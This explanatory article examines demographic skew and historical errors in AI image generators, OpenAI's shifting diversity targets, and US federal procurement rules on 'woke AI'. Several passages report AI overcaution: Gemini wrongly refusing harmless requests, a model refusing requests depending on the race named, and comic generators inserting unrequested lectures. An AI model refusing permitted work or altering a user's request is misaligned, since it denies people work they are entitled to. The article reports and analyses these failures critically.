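Open models are no more consistent. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared eight Western and Chinese models. Four produced far too many men, two produced over 80 percent women, and only Kolors and Wan2.1 were fairly balanced. All eight were far from the world's racial mix, and in six of them more than 80 percent of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. A fixed instruction to draw more women would improve the gender balance in some of these models and worsen it in others.

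Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used 150 prompts that suggest a person's likely race without stating it. Each named an occupation, a surname or a place in the United States, and they generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. They compared the results with census data using the total variation distance:

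distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is a group's share of the images and qᵢ is its share in the census data. A distance of 0.31 means that 31 percent of the images would have to show someone from another group to match the census.

Google's Imagen 4 Fast and the open model Flux Schnell both averaged 0.31, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo averaged 0.45. Imagen's average obscures how rarely it depicted Black people. Only 172 of its 15,000 images, about 1 percent, showed someone classified as Black, although the prompts included places and surnames with large Black populations. Whenever the Black share in the census was above 5 percent, the share in Imagen's images was lower. For "a person from Baltimore", it generated far too many white people.

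Stable Diffusion's images matched the census least closely but had the darkest and most varied skin tones. It also drew more Asian people than the US figures would predict, which would be a strength if the target were the world's population. Mucher and colleagues decline to choose a target. They note that 5 percent of US lawyers are Black, and let schools and companies decide whether pictures should match that figure or show a more equal future.

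The classifier was another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often disagreed with human reviewers about who looked Hispanic, so the figures for white and Hispanic people are less certain than the overall distances suggest. Counting groups also doesn't measure variety within them. In all three models, the people classified as Black resembled each other more than people in other groups did, so adding more of them would not necessarily add much variety.

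### When the picture tells a story

A portrait can avoid a stereotype by leaving the situation unclear, but a comic usually has to show who did what. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used 140 prompts from BBG, a test of social bias in text generation. Each prompt describes two people but leaves out which one played a certain role. In one, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help with an event. The researchers judged whether each picture followed the stereotype, reversed it or left the question open.

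Across four products from OpenAI and Google, 25.9 percent of photos followed the stereotype. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for four-panel comics. The table shows the results for English prompts in two of the products. Its "reversed" column is what remains after subtracting the other two published figures.

| | Followed | Reversed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
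| GPT-Image-2, photo | 18% | 15% | 68% |
| GPT-Image-2, comic | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| Nano Banana 2, photo | 17% | 10% | 72% |
| Nano Banana 2, comic | 45% | 36% | 19% |

At least for English prompts, comics forced the models to either follow or reverse the stereotype, and both became more common. GPT-Image-2 reversed it slightly more often than it followed it. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Park, Min and colleagues' conclusion that comics amplify stereotypes.

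The counts don't measure how the stories treat each person, though. The comics showed a truck driver who failed to help as confused or incompetent, but an optometrist who failed to help as busy. Some outputs also added unrequested messages, such as narration that "a person eats vegetables regardless of one's shape". A model that adds a lecture to avoid a stereotype has changed the request, much as early versions of DALL·E 3 did when they added people to scenes.

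Korean prompts produced stereotyped images 7.2 points more often on average. The pictures also mixed Korean text with other languages and showed overly traditional East Asian scenes. So a model that does reasonably well in English may still distort a setting when the user writes in another language.

### Does reasoning before drawing help?

A model that reasons about a request before drawing should be better at distinguishing subjects whose race and gender are open, such as a doctor, from those whose race and gender are known, such as a Founding Father. Friedrich and colleagues observed that image models do better when a word states a trait, as "firewoman" does, than when they must infer it from a word like "pope". A reasoning step could plausibly help by writing out that popes are men before the image model starts. The rewriting method that did best on their benchmark works this way.

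The evidence from finished products is weaker. GPT-4o's improvement from 92 to 97 percent fits the idea, since the same model processes the conversation and makes the picture. But DALL·E 3 also received prompts from a capable language model, and the two systems differ in training and design, so reasoning may not have caused the improvement. None of the audits above compared the same model with its reasoning on and off. Making that comparison with prompts for both doctors and Founding Fathers would test the idea directly.

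In Wan and colleagues' tests, a language model sometimes reasoned correctly that only men had taken part in an event but still planned a mixed-gender group. The thinking mode OpenAI introduced in 2026 can search the web for missing facts, but a search can't determine whether those facts or a diversity instruction should take priority.

Reasoning helps even less when a prompt has no single right answer. A model can correctly infer that a doctor could be of any race or gender and still draw the same kind of doctor every time, because it has no record of what it drew in other conversations. Producing a mix requires a random choice or a running count, and someone still has to choose the proportions.

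## How targets, complaints and politics move the policy

OpenAI described its target for underspecified prompts differently in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and Google stated another in 2024. The table shows what each target, taken literally, would require when a user in Lagos types "a doctor".

| Date | Where the target appeared | Target | Doctors for the user in Lagos |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | OpenAI's DALL·E 2 announcement | The world's population | A world mix, with Asian people the largest group |
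| October 2023 | OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card | A "broad range of identities and experiences" | Varied, in no stated proportions |
| December 2023 | Instructions extracted from ChatGPT | Equal chances for every descent | Black about one time in six |
| February 2024 | Google's product lead for Gemini | Google's global user base | The same mix as Google's users |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o report | Relevant context, and eventually the user's location | Mostly Black, once location counts |

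Complaints helped to shape OpenAI's 2022 policy. Users flagged biased images during the DALL·E 2 preview, which began that April, and OpenAI used those images to develop and evaluate its correction. This was a reasonable test, but it mainly showed whether the same complaints would stop. It was less likely to reveal errors that the correction itself might introduce, such as a racially mixed nineteenth-century Senate, because few users would have complained about such images before the correction existed.

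In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show more varied groups when a prompt didn't specify their makeup, even if the mix matched no actual region. This was more candid than the 2022 target but harder to check, because there is no census data to compare such a mix against.

OpenAI's 2025 target is the first to cover both doctors and Founding Fathers. OpenAI wanted the model to fill in missing details according to "relevant context", which would allow doctors, but not Founders, to vary in race and gender. It also put the user's request ahead of historical accuracy, so the model should draw a Black George Washington if a theater director requests one.

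Using the user's location is more doubtful. Someone in Oslo may need a picture of a doctor for a clinic in Lagos, and the user's location would then point to the wrong population. The goal also conflicts with the way OpenAI planned to measure progress, which was to increase entropy and the share of prompts that produce more than one group. Suppose that 95 percent of a country's people belong to one of the seven racial categories in OpenAI's test and 5 percent to another. Images that matched this country perfectly would have an entropy of

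−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) / ln 7 ≈ 0.10

On prompts for one person, GPT-4o scored 0.36 and DALL·E 3 scored 0.13. A generator that met the location goal in this country would therefore score worse than both.

OpenAI loosened other image rules in 2025. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior there, wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The Decoder suggested that competitors with fewer restrictions, such as xAI, may have added pressure. OpenAI also stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures and let them opt out instead. This change may have removed one cause of historical errors, because DALL·E 3's instructions had required ChatGPT to replace specific people with generic descriptions.

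OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The 2025 report had cited an earlier version as a reason to support uses such as "historical exploration". Such general principles could make a model refuse less often, but they don't determine what mix of doctors it should draw. Even a firm commitment to follow the user's intent doesn't determine the mix, because many people who type "a doctor" have no particular race in mind. A new Spec would change the defaults only if OpenAI also changed how it trains or instructs the image model.

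### What OpenAI stopped reporting

OpenAI's March 2025 report gave figures for both skewed defaults and historical errors. The company's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, and Images 2.5, from September, include no such figures.

| Results published for | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that violate policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
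| Harmless requests wrongly refused | Yes | No | No |
| Race, gender and skin tone in open prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong race or gender in fixed prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Dedicated tests of biological risk | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2026 tests use prompts written to provoke violent, sexual or otherwise prohibited pictures. Images 2.0 made 3,112 pictures in its standard mode. An automated grader judged that 685 of them violated policy, and OpenAI's safety checks caught all but 27 of those. For Images 2.5, OpenAI divided the results into nine categories of harm, such as hate and extremism. Depending on the version, between 1.1 and 1.4 percent of the prompts led to a harmful picture that the checks missed, compared with 1.6 percent for Images 2.0 on the same test.

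Wrongful refusals matter here because Google blamed its 2024 problems partly on an overcautious model. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its system accepted 99.3 percent of permitted requests in a test based on real use, and 85.6 percent in a harder set from people trying to make the system fail. The 2026 cards contain no results for either of the failures that Google admitted.

OpenAI may still be running these tests without publishing the results. Both 2026 cards focus on newer risks, such as realistic deepfakes and diagrams that could help someone make a biological weapon, which may explain the omission. But in 2025 OpenAI promised to improve its demographic results "in the coming months" and named the measures it would use, and outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise without the numbers.

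Less information is available about two other versions. The Images 2.0 card links to a system card for the original GPT-4o generator but only to a launch post for version 1.5. Version 2.6 has a card, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes in one line as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance (evidence that a picture came from AI). "Safety evaluations" could include demographic tests, but a similar heading in the two previous cards covered only prohibited content. Google's announcement of Gemini's relaunch in August 2024 also contained no results for images of people.

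### The executive order on "woke AI"

The Gemini images influenced US federal policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening section describes a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and another model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but accepted the same request for other races. The order names no companies, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects it to the 2024 images from Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

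The order attributes the historical errors to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google had blamed tuning that lacked the necessary exceptions. Both explanations could be true, but Google's suggests defining better when the diversity instruction applies, while the order's suggests dropping it.

The binding part of the order is narrower than its examples. Federal agencies may buy only large language models that developers built according to two principles:

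- **Truth-seeking.** When users want factual information or analysis, the model must be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

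The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", so a separate image model falls outside the requirement. But a chat model that rewrites image prompts produces natural language, so the requirement would arguably cover the component that probably caused Gemini's errors. Native image generation makes the boundary even less clear, because the same model generates both text and images.

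If the order's truth-seeking principle applied to images, it would arguably cover a request for the Founding Fathers, where the user wants a factual depiction, but not a request for "a doctor." Ideological neutrality is harder to apply to the doctor request. The order defines DEI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs," which could cover any diversity instruction. But a company that removed its instruction might be left with a model that draws white people nine times out of ten, and the order doesn't define a neutral mix. Because the order makes an exception for judgments that users can see, a company could argue that it complies if it publishes its diversity instruction or shows users the rewritten prompt, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

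### From the order to federal contracts

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so on its face the neutrality principle applies equally to any ideology. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

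At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. OpenAI's 2026 image cards seem to meet the last requirement, although they include no results on historical accuracy. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. The guidance gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. Paired requests for "a white doctor" and "a Black doctor" would work the same way, and could have shown whether Gemini refused one more often than the other.

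For image generators, agencies have to use the guidance only "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. The guidance sets no target mix and requires no particular test.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, then drafted a standard clause for buying AI. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies criticized the draft, and their objections included its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source models, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The version that took effect on October 19, 2026 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users want facts,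 according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

The clause still lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. If the government ends a contract because of a violation, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order's value.

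*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the clause applies to chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause would therefore cover a chatbot that also draws pictures, but probably not an image model sold separately. GSA issued the clause as an exception to its existing regulations and still has to go through formal rulemaking, so the terms could change.

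On October 20, the Pentagon told its purchasing staff in a memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. The memo came with templates for requesting documents and writing contracts, which staff can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Arguments over the order

The order's stated justification is that the government, as a customer, shouldn't buy tools that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order expresses reluctance to regulate AI in the private market and gives vendors latitude in how they comply. Its preference for disclosure is also reasonable, because users had to extract DALL·E 3's diversity rule from ChatGPT, and Google never published Gemini's. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some people who had commented on GSA's drafts were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how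 it would work in practice.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the December guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The guidance's text supports both points, since agencies receive bias results from the vendor and need to revise old contracts only "to the extent practicable". GSA's clause allows the government to run its own tests, which partly addresses the first objection.

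Another weakness is that the order's examples all concern what it regards as progressive bias, and none involves a generator that leaves out women or Black people. The order therefore gives companies a clear reason to avoid another image of a Black medieval pope, but a much weaker reason to change a generator that draws nearly all doctors as white by default. GSA's word "bias" is broad enough to cover both errors, but a contracting officer would still need a reference distribution to decide whether the images of doctors were biased.

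The order could also have made OpenAI less willing to publish demographic results. The timing is consistent with this, since the company reported them four months before the order and omitted them from its 2026 cards. But OpenAI has not given the order as a reason, and the guidance counts against this explanation because it invites agencies to ask for bias tests. The cards' focus on newer risks explains the omission at least as well.

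### Why some errors draw more complaints

If a generator draws a Black man among the signers of the Declaration of Independence, anyone who knows the history can prove the error with one screenshot. Showing that a generator draws too many white doctors requires a count over many pictures, because a single picture of a white doctor is not an error.

Suppose that 90 percent of a generator's doctors are white. If a user receives four pictures and each is an independent draw, the chance that all four show white people is

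0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

A second generator that draws white people 60 percent of the time would still produce four white doctors in about 13 percent of such sets. Seeing four in a row is some evidence of a skew, but it is easy to dismiss as chance. Twenty pictures would be much more convincing, because the first generator would show at least 18 white doctors about 68 percent of the time, and the second less than half of 1 percent of the time. But few users request 20 pictures of a doctor, and from late 2023 ChatGPT's instructions called for only one picture per request.

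Pictures generated from the same prompt are also less varied than independent draws would be. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of prompts asking for one person, 90 percent of the people DALL·E 3 generated were white. If each picture had been an independent draw, about 88 percent of prompts would have produced more than one race over 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Only 52 percent did. The results would be close to both figures if half the prompts produced only white people and the other half produced them 80 percent of the time. The chance that four pictures from one prompt all show white people would then be (1 + 0.8⁴) / 2, or about 70 percent. The four pictures look more uniform than independent draws would, but the user still can't tell whether other prompts would give a different result.

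Obvious errors also become hard to avoid when enough people use a product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one in a million contained a glaring historical mistake (a rate invented for illustration), that would be 4,000 a week, and any of them could spread online. A company that mainly reacts to complaints might weaken its diversity instruction even if skewed defaults affected far more pictures.

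The Gemini incident fits this idea fairly well. The early complaints concerned skewed results for ordinary requests, such as those for Swedish and American women, but the historical images became the symbol of the scandal. Google paused the feature within days, while OpenAI announced its correction for skewed defaults about three months after the DALL·E 2 preview began. The two products differed in many other ways, though, including how many people could use them.

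Some single pictures create pressure in the opposite direction. Google's testers had worried about dark-skinned people appearing for the prompt "rapist", and one such image could also cause a scandal. Companies can also find a skew without waiting for complaints, as OpenAI did in the early trial of DALL·E 3. They don't always fix visible errors quickly, and Firefly was still making the same mistakes months after Adobe's customers complained.

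Uneven visibility is therefore a plausible but unproven influence on the policy. To test it, a company would have to compare its complaint records with the actual rate of each kind of error.

### Ideology, haste and weak testing

Critics of Google blamed ideology. Ideology can help explain why a company chose to correct a skewed default and how strongly, but it doesn't explain why early versions of DALL·E 3 added a Filipino man to a palace of potato kings, or why Meta's generator struggled to draw Asian people beside white people. It also fits poorly with the 2026 audit, in which 96 percent of the people drawn by a newer Google model were white. Google's politics could have changed after 2024, but showing that would take evidence other than the pictures.

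Haste is a better explanation for Gemini's launch, because employees had reportedly asked for more time. It is a weaker explanation for Adobe, which had ample time to fix Firefly. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI released DALL·E 3 without a second rewriting step, because that step would slow every request no matter when the model launched.

Weak testing explains more of the cases. The measure OpenAI published in 2022 could not detect overcorrection. A few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed the errors in both Gemini and Firefly. When OpenAI published tests for both errors in 2025, GPT-4o had improved on both. This shows that a company can track the two problems together, though it doesn't prove that the tests caused the improvement. Testing isn't enough if managers ignore the results, as Solana's sources claim happened at Google.

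Because there is no agreed target, people can keep disputing the right share of Black or female doctors even after a company improves its model. The lack of a target doesn't explain images of a woman among the Founding Fathers, which companies could have recognized as inaccurate without settling what fair representation means for doctors.

The most convincing explanation combines these causes. Skewed training data gave several companies a similar problem, and adding diversity instructions was cheaper than retraining. The companies then did too little testing to catch the errors those instructions introduced. Visible mistakes and political pressure probably affected which problems they fixed first.

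### A cycle or separate mistakes?

OpenAI comes closest to a full cycle, in which a company corrects a skewed default, overcorrects, withdraws the correction because of complaints, and then sees the skew return. It added demographic words to DALL·E 2's prompts in 2022 and diversity instructions to DALL·E 3's in 2023, then removed those instructions from ChatGPT's system prompt by January 2024. The people DALL·E 3 generated were still overwhelmingly white in the 2025 tests. But OpenAI never explained the removal, so complaints may have had nothing to do with it. GPT-4o then reduced both the skew and the historical errors, which doesn't fit the cycle. The later, nearly all-white results for GPT Image 1.5 aren't comparable with the earlier ones, so they don't show that the skew returned.

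Google's image generators appear to have swung from Gemini's overcorrection in 2024 to the almost exclusively white people in the 2026 audit. Different models produced those results, and Google may not have intended either. Adobe's Firefly shows no such swing. It added the wrong people in 2023 and 2024, and still did so more often than other models in tests that Friedrich and colleagues published in 2025. Meta's products made both kinds of error within about a month in 2024, too quickly for one to look like a reaction to the other.

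The record therefore suggests separate companies making similar mistakes more than an industry-wide cycle. The timing of the tests also explains part of the apparent pattern. Journalists tested Meta's and Adobe's generators for historical errors after the Gemini scandal, so reports clustered in early 2024 even though the problem in Adobe's Firefly was older.

Running the same prompts on every new version of a company's image generator would show whether its images swing between erasure and distortion. OpenAI already had prompts to test for both errors in March 2025.
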